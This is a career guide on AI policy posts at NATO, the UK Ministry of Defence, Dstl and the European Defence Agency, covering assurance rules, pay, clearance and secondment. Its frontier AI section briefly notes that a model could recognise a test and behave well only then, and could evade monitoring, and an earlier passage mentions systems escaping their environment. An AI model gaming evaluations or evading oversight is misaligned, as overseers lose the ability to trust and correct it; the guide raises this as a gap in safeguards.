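# AI policy careers in European defence: NATO, the UK Ministry of Defence, Dstl and the European Defence Agency

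## Which bodies make defence AI policy in Europe, and what posts do they offer?

AI policy work in European defence is civilian office work on how armed forces develop, buy and use artificial intelligence. Staff write strategies, set rules for the teams that build AI systems, and gather evidence that a system is safe and reliable enough for a stated use (known as assurance). The four main employers are NATO, the alliance of 32 North American and European countries; the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD), which runs the British armed forces; the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MOD's research agency; and the European Defence Agency (EDA), through which EU governments cooperate on military capabilities and research.

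Safety-minded people, who choose a career mainly to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, sometimes consider such jobs. They reason that armed forces will adopt AI with or without them, and that whoever drafts the rules can make some bad outcomes less likely. They have four outcomes in mind. 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a guide to security careers from a nonprofit that advises on high-impact work, describes two: people may steal or manipulate powerful models and misuse them, or a system may break out of its environment to pursue goals its makers never intended (loss of control). Defence adds accidents, where a system fails in conditions nobody tested, and escalation, where machine-speed advice leads governments into a war, or a wider war, that they did not want.

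The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) commits the department to considering "extreme and even existential risks", seeking dialogue that lowers the chance of miscalculation between states, and keeping human political control of British nuclear weapons at all times. These commitments appear in one paragraph of an executive summary that is mostly about adopting AI faster.

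### NATO: headquarters and the accelerator

NATO decides by consensus. Every ally sits on the governing body, the North Atlantic Council, and any one can block a text. The civilian International Staff at headquarters in Brussels drafts texts and revises them with the national delegations until none objects. Defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy this way in October 2021, with six Principles of Responsible Use, and the allies revised it in July 2024. A forum of national representatives, the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB), works on putting the principles into practice.

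NATO's AI policy is a political commitment. NATO can decide how its own commands and agencies use AI, but it cannot order France or Poland to test a drone in a particular way; each government has to write the commitment into its own rules. An official at NATO headquarters therefore helps write language that 32 governments will quote, but has very little control over what they do with it.

DIANA, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, is a separate organisation with its own board, on which the allies sit. Nearly all of its work is supporting companies. It runs competitions for those whose technology has both military and civilian uses, and gives the winners funding, mentoring and access to test centres. On 29 October 2026 it signed its latest agreement, a memorandum of understanding with Ukraine to develop and test technologies together and bring their innovation networks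 closer (NATO, 2026). DIANA does not write the alliance's AI policy, though its staff may have to apply that policy when they choose and test products. A safety-minded person who wants to shape rules would therefore find little of that work there.

### The Ministry of Defence after its reorganisation

The MOD has the most direct power of the four. The Secretary of State for Defence, an elected politician, directs it. Its leaders can issue instructions that bind staff and the armed forces, and that apply to suppliers through contracts. JSP 936, its internal directive on dependable AI, is one such instruction.

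It is harder to say who writes AI policy inside the MOD. In its 2022 strategy, the MOD stated that AI had "no single overall owner" in defence and split the coordination between two teams. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU) would set the policy frameworks for developing, adopting and using AI, and the Defence AI Centre (DAIC) would be the focal point for research, development and technical questions. When ministers later appeared before the House of Commons Defence Committee, its chair said the department had "lots of different bodies, strategies and frameworks" for AI, and named both teams as examples.

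This split was still in place in October 2025. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on how its organisations govern AI, describes the DAU as the AI policy and strategy team in the Department of State, the part of the MOD that advises ministers, and the DAIC as the developer of central guidance and assurance frameworks. Defence Online (2026) reported that the MOD declared its National Armaments Director Group fully established on 13 April 2026. The department's digital and data teams now belong to that group, and so does AI delivery.

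The DAIC still exists, but the Ministry of Defence (MOD) has used two names for it. The MOD press office's *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer*, from August 2026, calls it the Defence AI Centre, "the MOD's centre for AI delivery". The MOD's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*, a web page about a taskforce announced in June 2026, calls it the Defence AI *and Autonomy* Centre. The DAU was working under its own name on 3 December 2025, when its head briefed outside advisers, but neither of those 2026 pages mentions it. A merger of the two teams would explain the longer name, but neither page announces one, and the name may be loose drafting.

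Policy and delivery now overlap. When the MOD recruited a chief AI and data officer in March 2026, its *Chief Artificial Intelligence & Data Officer* advert made the postholder responsible for directing the DAIC, setting mandatory AI standards and holding the teams that build and use AI to account. Binding rules can therefore also come from the delivery side. The new taskforce, TF RAID, sits outside both teams. It has £100 million, reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, and works on intelligence analysis, the electromagnetic environment, military planning and autonomous systems. The MOD measures its success in "operational advantage delivered". Candidates who want to do policy should check the duties and reporting line in an advert, since the unit's name may be out of date.

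### Dstl

Dstl is an executive agency, so it belongs to the MOD but has its own chief executive. Its scientists do research, test equipment and advise. They decide how to run their studies, but ministers, commanders and procurement officials decide what to do with the findings. Their advice on AI can still influence those decisions, because policy staff need someone to tell them whether a proposed test is possible. The MOD now refers its senior officers to the introductory guide to AI assurance that Dstl wrote.

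Dstl also works with other bodies. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre* profile, which predates the reorganisation, lists a Dstl division as one of the three groups that supplied the centre's core team. Dstl also founded a research centre for basic problems in defence AI with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science. The money came through the MOD's Chief Scientific Adviser, according to Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence*.

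Dstl's position within the MOD may be changing. In October 2026 the MOD appointed its first Director General Innovation, who will lead about 4,800 experts and scientists, according to EconoTimes' *UK Names Anthony Reeves to Lead National Armaments Innovation Area*. Dstl has a similar headcount, so the new innovation area probably includes most of the laboratory.

### The European Defence Agency and the gap in the EU AI Act

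EU governments created the EDA in 2004. The EU's High Representative for foreign affairs heads it, and a steering board of national defence ministers decides what it studies and which projects it offers. The board cannot make law or compel a government to join a project, and much of the staff's work is bringing national experts together and finding positions they can all accept. A working group of these experts produced TAID, the agency's 2025 white paper on trustworthy military AI, which makes non-binding recommendations.

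More binding rules come as conditions on funding, most of which the European Commission controls. The Commission runs the European Defence Fund, whose founding regulation bars it from paying for lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility of meaningful human control over strikes on people. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. EDA officials can advise on such funding conditions, but they have no budget of that size on which to impose them.

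Article 2(3) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not its owner, so it applies to a private contractor's targeting software as well as a ministry's. But if a company sells the same drone software to an army and a police force, the Act covers the police version. An explanatory recital adds that a military system comes under the Act once somebody puts it to civilian use, even temporarily. Many of the companies that DIANA supports make products with both military and civilian uses.

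The recital gives two grounds for the exclusion: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and public international law is the better framework for regulating lethal force. The laws of war still apply to military AI systems, but they give little guidance on how much test data is enough or who must sign off a software update. Defence bodies write their own AI rules to answer such questions. The MOD would need its own rules anyway, because Britain has left the EU.

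### What the posts involve

The most common way in for a generalist is as a strategy or policy adviser. In November 2021, Government Science and Engineering's *Defence Science and Technology* (2021) advertised for a strategic policy adviser in the team that writes policy for the MOD's Chief Scientific Adviser and coordinates research with other countries. The advert is old, but the team's head, Chris Moore-Bick, was still running both the team and the DAU four years later. The attendance list in the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) includes an "AI Ethics Policy Adviser" and a "Policy Adviser, DAU". People in these jobs draft papers, collect objections from lawyers and commanders, brief their seniors and organise the meetings where outsiders comment.

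The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) has already announced some of the AI policy documents its staff will write over the next few years. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, a June 2026 letter to all staff, the defence secretary and the department's top officials said they would produce a regular brief on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), an assessment of how AI changes deterrence, and a legal and ethical framework for using AI. A safety-minded adviser would particularly want to work on the deterrence assessment. The officials also want to explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways to evaluate any model from any supplier quickly. The letter commits the MOD to getting frontier models onto its systems, at every level of secrecy, as soon as possible.

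Assurance and ethics specialists work closer to the systems. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) advertised for an AI Assurance Lead in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, with applications closing on 12 January 2026. The postholder runs a programme of guidance, governance and software tools for project teams across defence, manages a small staff and advises on safe and ethical use. The job is more about getting hundreds of other people to test and document properly than about testing models. The centre's stated mission is to give the MOD a decisive edge through AI.

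Foresight analysts study what may happen in ten or twenty years. Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command in Norfolk, Virginia, that prepares the alliance's forces for future wars, has recruited for this work. An undated copy of the advert, NATO's *Analyst (Strategic Trends)*, describes scanning for political, technological, economic and environmental trends with a focus on Russia, running workshops, writing reports and presenting them to senior leaders. It mentions AI only as a tool the analyst might use. Anyone who took the job to work on AI risk would have to make the case for studying it once in post.

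Research managers choose, fund and supervise studies. For example, Dstl's partner, the Alan Turing Institute, recently advertised a permanent post in its new defence centre for "AI for Data-Driven Advantage", with applications closing on 26 July 2026. The researcher works across several projects on how defence uses AI and reports to a co-director of the institute's defence and national security programme.

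### One paper from draft to adoption

The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper on ethical AI gives some idea of how much a drafter can change, because the ministry later released minutes from its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, a group of academics, engineers and campaigners. Under the ministry's terms of reference, the panel gives advice but has no decision-making authority.

On 1 March 2021, a DAU official brought draft principles and a list of questions about them to the Ministry of Defence's AI ethics advisory panel. The *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) record that a panellist urged the group to avoid "sci-fi concerns" and focus on practical problems, and that the department's most senior civil servant agreed. An official who wanted the principles to cover loss of control would have had to argue against this advice from early on.

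By October the principles had grown into a paper with the working title "Approaches to Safe and Responsible AI". According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) for the October meeting, the DAU was to review what the paper should include on lethal autonomous weapons and make sure that it named the panellists. The MOD adopted the finished paper, the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), on 14 June 2022. It has an annex on each subject. The MOD redacted long passages of the minutes before releasing them, so outsiders cannot tell whose wording was used where, but the sequence is clear enough. Officials wrote the first version, chose the questions, and turned a vague instruction to "review" something into wording. Ministers then approved a text whose structure was largely settled.

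In January 2024, the MOD's AI Ethics Advisory Panel heard that drafting JSP 936, the directive that put the principles into practice, had taken up the past year. The *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) show that by May officials no longer wanted comments on the text and asked only about how to carry it out. Someone who joined the team that spring would have been too late to change the wording, even though the directive didn't come into force for another six months.

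In December 2025, Moore-Bick asked the panel how to refresh the policy. Members wanted the new text to cover AI agents and to recognise developments that point towards artificial general intelligence and their possible implications for human control. They had last met in February and asked to meet more often. In a letter of June 2026, the leadership promised a new Defence Strategic Approach to AI, with a detailed plan from each part of the department.

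## What does safety work inside these bodies involve, and does it change anything?

Much of the safety work in these bodies consists of getting project teams to follow written rules. The MOD's rules have led to new posts, training and annual reports, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the rules have changed any particular system.

### An image-recognition tool under JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, is a directive that took effect in November 2024. Staff have to comply where the text uses "must", and are expected to follow good practice as far as they can where it uses "should".

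Suppose the Army wants software that finds armoured vehicles in drone footage and marks them for an analyst. The directive applies as soon as someone sees that AI might do the job. The team must take legal advice and identify its Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who answers for the ethical principles in that part of defence. It must also assess the project's ethical risks against five principles.

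The human-centricity principle means listing everyone the tool could affect, including people it may help to target, and weighing the good and bad effects on each group. The MOD separates intended military effects from harms, so helping to destroy an enemy tank would not in itself count against the tool.

The team names who is responsible for each part of the work, such as the accuracy of the training images, and records where a human makes the decisions. If the Army later wanted the tool to guide a weapon, the team would have to do this again.

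Understanding means analysts know enough about the tool to judge when to doubt it. The MOD accepts that nobody may be able to explain why a neural network marked a particular shape, and relies instead on tests of the network's overall performance.

Bias and harm mitigation requires checking for skewed data. A model trained on footage of one country's farmland might mistake another country's tractors for armoured vehicles.

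Reliability takes the most engineering. The team must define the conditions the tool is built for, such as the terrain, weather, altitude and camera. Engineers call these conditions the tool's operational design domain. The team must then show that the tool performs well enough inside those conditions and behaves safely outside them. It needs separate sets of images for training the model, for the developers' own tests, and for verification by a different team. It also has to study how an enemy might fool the tool or tamper with its training data.

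The team then combines the likelihood and impact of the risks into one of five ratings, which determines who must approve the project.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The MOD's second permanent secretary, one of its top civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, here the Army, which can delegate the decision |

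The rating covers only the risk that remains once the safeguards are working as intended. For example, the vehicle detector might be rated moderate if an analyst checks every mark, and the Army could then approve it alone. A team that is too confident in its safeguards can therefore rate a dangerous project too low for it to reach senior officials. Challenging that confidence may be the most useful part of an assurance specialist's job. If AI is used in weapons, the team must refer it to the DAU, the MOD's AI policy team, when the ethical risk is high enough that the top of the department must own it.

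Once the tool is in use, the Army must monitor its performance and operating conditions at "an appropriate rate", but the directive sets no specific interval. Each retrained version has to pass tests of its old abilities as well as its new ones. If the tool starts to behave unacceptably, the Army must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it, though the directive does not specify who orders the withdrawal. Each year, the board of each major defence organisation must send the second permanent secretary a statement on AI ethics, backed by evidence that an auditor could check.

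The cover note softens the directive, describing it as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. It asks teams that cannot comply to understand the risk and plan how they will. It also says the MOD thinks most ideas for AI systems can be made acceptable with the right process. Someone who joins the MOD hoping to stop certain projects outright would be working against that view.

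### The first year of practice

In October 2025 the Ministry of Defence published a summary of the first statements from its RAISOs. The summary described responsible AI practice as being at a "formative stage". Seventeen organisations had appointed a RAISO, from the Royal Navy to the nuclear weapons establishment AWE, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. A minority were not yet using AI.

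Every RAISO's statement mentioned the shortage of qualified people, which the report calls the most significant challenge. Some RAISOs relied on technical experts who helped alongside their main jobs, and the larger organisations wanted dedicated teams. Officials were still working out how to turn the general policy into instructions for particular uses. RAISOs set up the procedures, delegate the work and make sure serious risks reach someone senior, but they do not test or certify systems themselves.

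The evidence on results is weak because each organisation reported on itself. The summary does not give the number of systems at each risk rating or describe any project that was halted or redesigned. It reports that JSP 936 gave some teams more confidence to proceed, which may be good if their systems were safe, but is not evidence that the directive helped anyone identify unsafe ones.

The AI Ethics Advisory Panel offers some outside challenge. It comments on draft policy, suggests good practice from elsewhere and reviews real cases. By October 2025 it had met ten times in over four years. With so few meetings and no decision-making power, it can influence policy but can hardly supervise individual projects.

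Contracts are a more practical weakness. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the duty to monitor AI systems has not yet been turned into concrete contract terms. The MOD's standard conditions on intellectual property were originally written for patents, designs and technical manuals, not for training data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

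For the vehicle detector, this could mean that the Army must notice when accuracy falls, while the supplier has no duty to report it, retrain the model or hand over what another company would need to fix it. The Army could negotiate such terms itself, but the RAISOs also reported a pressing need for more consistent terms. Meanwhile, the MOD has sped up purchasing. Since April 2026 it has had a three-month route for buying software and AI, whereas contracts worth over £20 million used to take six and a half years on average.

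CSIS recommends that contracts pay for monitoring and retraining throughout a system's life, and specify in advance which warning signs would trigger a decision to retrain and who would make it. Drafting such a clause is unglamorous, but a good standard clause would apply to many systems, and suppliers would have to honour it even after the official who wrote it had moved on.

### Did the MOD take its critics' advice?

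In June 2022, a week after the MOD published its strategy, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues responded in *The UK Defence AI Strategy* with recommendations that give another way to check progress. They worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, and at two research centres with similar interests. They had commented on drafts of the strategy, and they list its promise to consider existential risks among the commitments that reflect their recommendations. This is fairly good evidence that safety-minded people can get a sentence into a defence strategy, although it is their own account.

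Their four recommendations asked for more than sentences, and the MOD's record on them is mixed.

They wanted the MOD to explain how it would adapt its safety rules to AI, and to set some red lines in advance for when the risks outweigh the benefits. JSP 936 provides much of that explanation, with detailed requirements on data, testing and retraining that older software rules lacked. But the MOD declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, saying that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. Under the directive, AI "must not be adopted" where it is too hard to assure, but each project decides when that is the case.

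The MOD has partly followed the advice to recruit and train people in responsible innovation, AI ethics and AI safety. It has advertised for an assurance lead and trained some staff in ethics, and CSIS says it plans to appoint a head of the AI profession. The RAISOs' complaints show that it still has too few qualified people. Their report mentions legal, ethical, cyber and technical experts, but no specialists in the safety of advanced AI.

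Whittlestone and colleagues also suggested the "three lines" model of risk management, in which some staff own a risk, others oversee those staff, and a third group independently checks both. The MOD has built something like the first two lines, with project leaders owning risks and RAISOs overseeing them. Independent checking is weaker, because the directive recommends an independent ethics assurance mechanism for large or ethically risky projects (they "should" have one) but does not require it.

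The last recommendation was to set up an advisory panel on extreme risks from AI in defence. Neither JSP 936 nor the RAISO report mentions one. The MOD may have handled the subject in secret or given it to another body, but no part of its published system for responsible AI obviously covers it.

### NATO's principles and the EDA's white paper

NATO's six Principles of Responsible Use are similar to the MOD's five. Military AI should be lawful, and a human should be responsible for it. People should be able to understand its outputs and trace how it produced them. It should work reliably in its intended uses, and its developers should reduce unwanted bias. The remaining principle, governability, is that people should be able to detect unintended behaviour and disengage or switch off the system.

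When NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, it added a short passage describing frontier models as multi-purpose, capable of complex tasks and different in their risks from narrow AI. It called the safety concerns from emerging AI "significant, particularly for military use". In response, NATO said it would promote responsible behaviour and use its influence on international norms. The strategy sets no tests that a frontier model must pass, and its opening paragraph calls it vital for NATO to use such technologies as soon as possible.

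Each ally nominates one expert to DARB, the board that works on putting the principles into practice. The board writes toolkits and a certification standard for the AI development process. NATO requires the leaders of its own AI projects to assess themselves periodically against the principles, and its commands and agencies will have to comply with the standard once the board issues it. In November 2024 the MOD described the standard as still in development. Allies can choose whether to adopt any of this. The board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly, so a member who proposes a demanding test will probably have to justify the delay.

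National rules can still clash when allies fight together. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two allies share a system that finds and strikes targets faster than a person can meaningfully review. NATO has not settled whose limit applies, or who is accountable, when one country permits a strike that the other would forbid. Oktenli proposes that, before anyone fields such a system, each country declare its limits in a form the system can read. A NATO official could work on this without asking all 32 allies to agree on the same limit.

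The European Defence Agency's contribution is more technical. Its *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (TAID, 2025) proposes that developers assess a system's risks before the critical design review, when engineers examine the detailed design. Developers would link each risk to properties they can measure, such as robustness or controllability, choose safeguards, and then test them. The buyer would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The developers of the vehicle detector, for example, might measure how far its accuracy drops in rain or when the camera angle changes, and keep measuring after delivery.

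The white paper is not binding, and its writers were mostly volunteers. Ten of the sixteen named authors worked for companies, including Airbus, Thales and the missile maker MBDA. That probably made the advice more practical, but it also means the industry helped write the expectations it would have to meet. The paper may matter most if a government or the European Defence Fund copies parts of it into a contract.

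Some of its advice will be hard to reconcile with thorough testing. Armed forces may want to update a model overnight for the next day's mission, and TAID recommends approving such changes in stages. CSIS also wants Britain to create a faster approval route, but only for routine updates, with full checks whenever the system's design, setting or risks change. Deciding which updates count as routine would be an important job for an assurance specialist.

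### Frontier AI and loss of control

All these rules suit a vehicle detector better than a frontier model. JSP 936 covers large language models and warns that their plausible errors can lead people to make bad decisions. But it relies on testing a system across a defined set of conditions. An officer might ask a general-purpose model to summarise a report, plan a convoy and write software, and no team could list in advance every task it might be given. The practical answer is to approve the model only for certain uses and test those, which gives up some of the flexibility that made it attractive.

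TAID recommends a separate evaluation framework for general-purpose AI in mission planning, threat analysis and decision support. The framework would check for accuracy, transparency, robustness and legal compliance, and guard against problems such as false information, bias and leaks of military secrets. A safety-minded official could help build this framework and argue for a wider set of tests.

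Loss of control gets much less attention, though several requirements would help against it. NATO wants people to be able to switch systems off, and the MOD requires teams to limit what a system can do, to consider unexpected effects when several systems interact, and to halt work if "catastrophic risks are present". But these safeguards work only if someone notices the problem. A model could pass a test by recognising it and behaving well, and JSP 936 contains no instruction to check for this or for attempts to evade monitoring. The sample risks in the European Defence Agency's *Risk Assessment Guideline for AI-Based Systems Annex* (2025) include poor data, enemy attacks, hardware failures and the loss of human skills, but not loss of control.

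Safety work has a better chance of making a difference through the coming revision of the MOD's policy than through the existing directive, which is already structured around systems with well-defined tasks. The MOD's ethics panel wants the revised policy to cover AI agents and human control.

### Washington and Geneva

The International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), an Estonian think tank, argued in a November brief that European officials can no longer assume that the United States broadly shares NATO's principles or that American weapons will comply with them. It said that competition with China has led Washington to "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's AI strategy, and that American policy now prioritises speed and rejects regulatory constraints. The German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* likewise finds that Washington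 has moved away from an international blueprint for responsible military AI.

The Estonian brief may overstate the contrast, because using frontier AI as soon as possible is also a goal of NATO's strategy and of the MOD's leaders. Still, the change creates work for European officials. Under JSP 936, a RAISO must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it. If American suppliers face fewer demands at home, British buyers may have to ask for more evidence themselves. NATO officials have a harder problem, because the alliance needs American consent for any stronger text.

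The same need for consensus limits the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 states supported a legally binding agreement at the midpoint of November's conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. But all 128 parties had to agree, and Ziegler (2026) writes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that they could not settle on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, attributes the failure to Russia.

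On 21 November the conference told governments "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. Their experts have two years to draft it, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Defence ministries will need lawyers, engineers and policy advisers who can explain what a proposed rule would mean for a real weapon, such as how much a commander must know before activating it or how long it may search for targets. A small improvement in the wording could affect many countries' forces, but any one government can still block the text. Even a strong agreement would probably leave out the general-purpose models that advise the people who use the weapons.

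## Who can get these posts, and is the route neglected?

Citizenship decides where most people can apply. According to NATO's *How to apply*, headquarters hires only nationals of the 32 allies. The European Defence Agency (EDA) hires nationals of its participating countries, which are all 27 EU members according to its *Latest publications* page. An Irish or Austrian citizen can therefore work for the EDA but not NATO, and a Briton can work for NATO but not the EDA. Dstl is the strictest, taking only British citizens and asking dual nationals to try other defence employers. The MOD restricts some posts to UK nationals, so candidates have to check each advert.

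Required experience and pay vary more by post. Four recent adverts illustrate the range: NATO's *Officer, Innovation and Technology Adoption*, the MOD's AI Assurance Lead, Dstl's *CyberFirst Graduate*, and a counter-drone post in the European Defence Agency's *EDA Recruitment* (2026).

| Employer and post | Experience | Contract | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO headquarters, innovation officer | Degree and 3 years | 3 years, renewable for up to 3 more | €6,713 a month |
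| MOD, AI Assurance Lead | Record of leading risk, safety or ethics assurance in a large organisation | Usually permanent | £61,630 a year |
| Dstl, graduate entrant | Science or engineering degree through a government cyber bursary | Usually permanent | £31,641 a year |
| EDA, counter-drone project officer | Degree and 6 years in defence | 4 years, renewable once for 4 more | €8,911 a month, plus allowances |

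The posts closest to AI policy tend to require years of relevant work. In August 2026 NATO was recruiting a head of AI capability development and governance at Allied Command Transformation in Norfolk. The postholder drafts policy papers, oversees technical standards for AI safety and security, and supports DARB, which the command co-leads. Few jobs in the alliance better fit the aims of someone concerned with AI safety. But applicants needed six years' experience managing digital technology in defence, security or international organisations, so somebody straight from a university AI safety lab would not have qualified.

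The Ministry of Defence was more open to outsiders when it sought its assurance lead. It wanted deep knowledge of AI ethics and safety, but candidates' management experience could come from any large, complex organisation. Somebody who had built safety procedures for a hospital group or an AI company could have argued that they qualified.

People early in their careers have fewer choices. NATO's Young Professionals Programme had a track in AI and operations research in 2026 that paid €5,235 a month, according to NATO's *YPP, Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research Analysis*. The track is closer to data analysis than to policy.

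The Brussels posts call for a second language. NATO's innovation officer needs to be proficient in English or French and have an elementary grasp of the other. The EDA wants a good working command of a second EU language, and tests native English speakers on their second language. Both organisations reject applications written with generative AI.

NATO headquarters salaries are tax-free and much higher than British pay. NATO DIANA's Head of Marketing and Communications would earn about £106,500 a year (£8,878 a month) in London, over £40,000 more than the person in charge of AI assurance at the MOD. Adverts collected by Manchester Digital, a trade body for technology companies, list MOD base pay of £44,590 at a middle grade and £59,690 one grade higher. Pay may be one reason the MOD's responsible AI officers keep reporting a shortage of qualified people.

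NATO contracts have a different drawback, which is that an official could easily leave before anyone has applied the standard they helped to write. The innovation officer can stay for at most six years unless they win an indefinite contract, because "turnover is desirable for political reasons". The governance post in Norfolk lasts only three years.

### Security clearance

Successful candidates also need security clearance, a government check that lets them see classified information. They can't get it in advance because the employer has to request it. For NATO posts, the candidate's own government carries out the check, which takes from several months to a year. NATO warns people not to leave their current job in the meantime. The EDA can let a recruit start before being cleared, but may dismiss anyone who has no clearance by the end of probation.

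Britain has two main levels of security clearance. A Security Check covers SECRET material. Developed Vetting covers TOP SECRET material and includes a long interview and questions about the candidate's partner. Security Cleared Jobs' *How long does it take to obtain security clearance in the UK?* puts the usual wait at six weeks for a Security Check and six to nine months for Developed Vetting.

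The government's vetting service aims to be faster, finishing 85% of Security Checks within 25 days and 85% of Developed Vetting cases within 95. In April 2022 it completed only 7% of Developed Vetting cases on time, according to *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. Jarvis (2025), a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in *United Kingdom Security Vetting* that the service was now meeting all its targets. When asked five months later for the longest recent wait, Jarvis (2026) declined in *Defence* to give it on national security grounds. Typical cases are probably faster now, but nobody outside government can say how long a complicated one takes.

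Residence rules may exclude some of the people who know most about frontier AI. Dstl expects candidates to have lived in the UK for the past five years, or ten if the post needs Developed Vetting. A British researcher who moved to San Francisco in 2023 to work at an AI company would not meet either requirement. People who already have clearance have an advantage. NATO's *Staff Officer (2030 Digitalisation)*, an advert for an AI engineer in Norway, promised them priority because the project was urgent.

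### Secondment

A secondment is a temporary posting in which a government lends an official to another body. At NATO, the official takes unpaid leave from the home ministry, signs a NATO contract, and can go back when it ends. At the EDA, the home employer keeps paying the official's salary.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2016/1352* (2016) sets out the EDA's rules for seconded experts. An expert must have worked for the home employer for at least a year, have three years' relevant experience, and get a letter of sponsorship from the national authorities. The first posting can last up to three years, and the total is normally four. Public research institutes can also send people, so a scientist at a national defence laboratory could go.

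The European Defence Agency's *2026 Staff Establishment Plan* reserves 29 of the 178 authorised posts for seconded experts. Outsiders can't apply for those, however well they understand AI. A secondee knows what the home ministry will accept, and may later return there, where international principles have to be turned into national instructions. That could make four years in Brussels more useful than the agency's limited powers suggest.

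Experts seconded to the EDA may not take instructions from their own government, and they need permission to publish anything about the EU's work. Anyone trying to influence the public debate on military AI would have to stop during the posting. The home employer can end the posting with three months' notice.

### Ways in from outside

In Britain, an outsider can apply for many MOD and Dstl posts through the ordinary civil service jobs site. Some continental governments are harder to join mid-career. *AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans*, an anonymous 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the German civil service as a career for life. Few people there switch between government and think tanks. A German who is unsure about government work therefore has good reason to test it early, for example with an internship.

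Think tank staff can sometimes influence a policy document without joining the ministry, as Whittlestone and her colleagues did by commenting on drafts of Britain's defence AI strategy. The 2020 post's author has a weak impression that think tanks have less influence in continental Europe than in the United States. Think tanks also often want applicants to have a postgraduate degree, and sometimes a doctorate.

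Academics can join expert groups while keeping their jobs. One researcher at Delft University of Technology joined discussions of the EDA's TAID working group online and in Brussels. The university's entry for the group's *White Paper Trustworthiness For AI in Defence* (Costa Giraldo, De Jonge and colleagues) records contributions to the chapters on defining AI and on the law. EU defence ministries approved the paper in December 2024. A few meetings and some drafting gave the researcher a hearing from the officials who may one day write binding rules.

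Companies also employ people to deal with defence ministries. In July 2026 Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a maternity cover post in London, leading Google DeepMind's national security work in the UK and Europe. The job involves building relationships with defence, intelligence and NATO officials and advising the company's leaders on AI security and governance. The postholder might affect which models an army can get and on what terms, as very few civil servants can. But they would be working for a potential supplier, and might find it hard to argue that the army should wait.

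### Does the 2020 case still hold?

The 2020 post also compares defence careers with the alternatives. Its author had been thinking about the question for about a year and calls much of the analysis "fairly superficial", but the argument is clear enough to check against later events.

National governments set foreign and security policy, while NATO and EU staff help to set agendas, plan and look ahead. Even someone who wants to end up at NATO should therefore start in a national post. Moving from a ministry to an international body is easier than the reverse, and governments supply most of NATO's senior civilian staff. Job adverts from 2026 support this advice. The EDA asked for six years' experience in defence, and the NATO governance post required a basic understanding of how countries or the alliance develop military capabilities.

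The author then ranks NATO above the EU for military AI because Europeans coordinate with the United States there. A European position without American backing would count for little, given the American lead in AI and military power. This argument has weakened. The United States has moved away from shared rules on responsible military AI, so a NATO official may spend years on a text that the Americans won't strengthen. Meanwhile, the EU attaches conditions to its defence funding, and the EDA has grown from 159 authorised posts in 2025 to 178 in 2026. NATO is probably still the better choice for someone who wants to write AI rules, since its own commands will have to follow the certification standard that DARB is developing, and the EDA has nothing comparable.

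The comparison with America is the most disputable step. The author thought US national security posts had more impact because the US had more global influence, more advanced AI and more jobs within reach, but added that "the balance might flip" if hundreds of people from the effective altruism movement went into US policy and very few into European policy.

The US still leads in AI, but the comparison is less relevant to most Europeans because they can't easily get the American jobs. According to the post, a European would need an employer willing to sponsor a visa, and then six to ten years to become a citizen and qualify for the relevant government roles. A Dane choosing a career in 2026 is more likely to compare the Danish defence ministry with a European think tank or an AI company.

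### What exactly is neglected?

Nobody has published a count of safety-minded people in European defence bodies or in Washington, so the author's condition for the balance to reverse is impossible to check. Career advice gives some indirect evidence. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, updated in September 2026, links to reviews of nine AI-focused paths, including hardware, grantmaking and work related to China. None is about European defence, and the organisation's review of national security work concerns American posts. The job board page with the DeepMind vacancy showed eight other jobs, seven of them wholly or partly in Washington and none at a European defence body. That is a tiny sample, and the page may have displayed these jobs because they were similar to the DeepMind vacancy.

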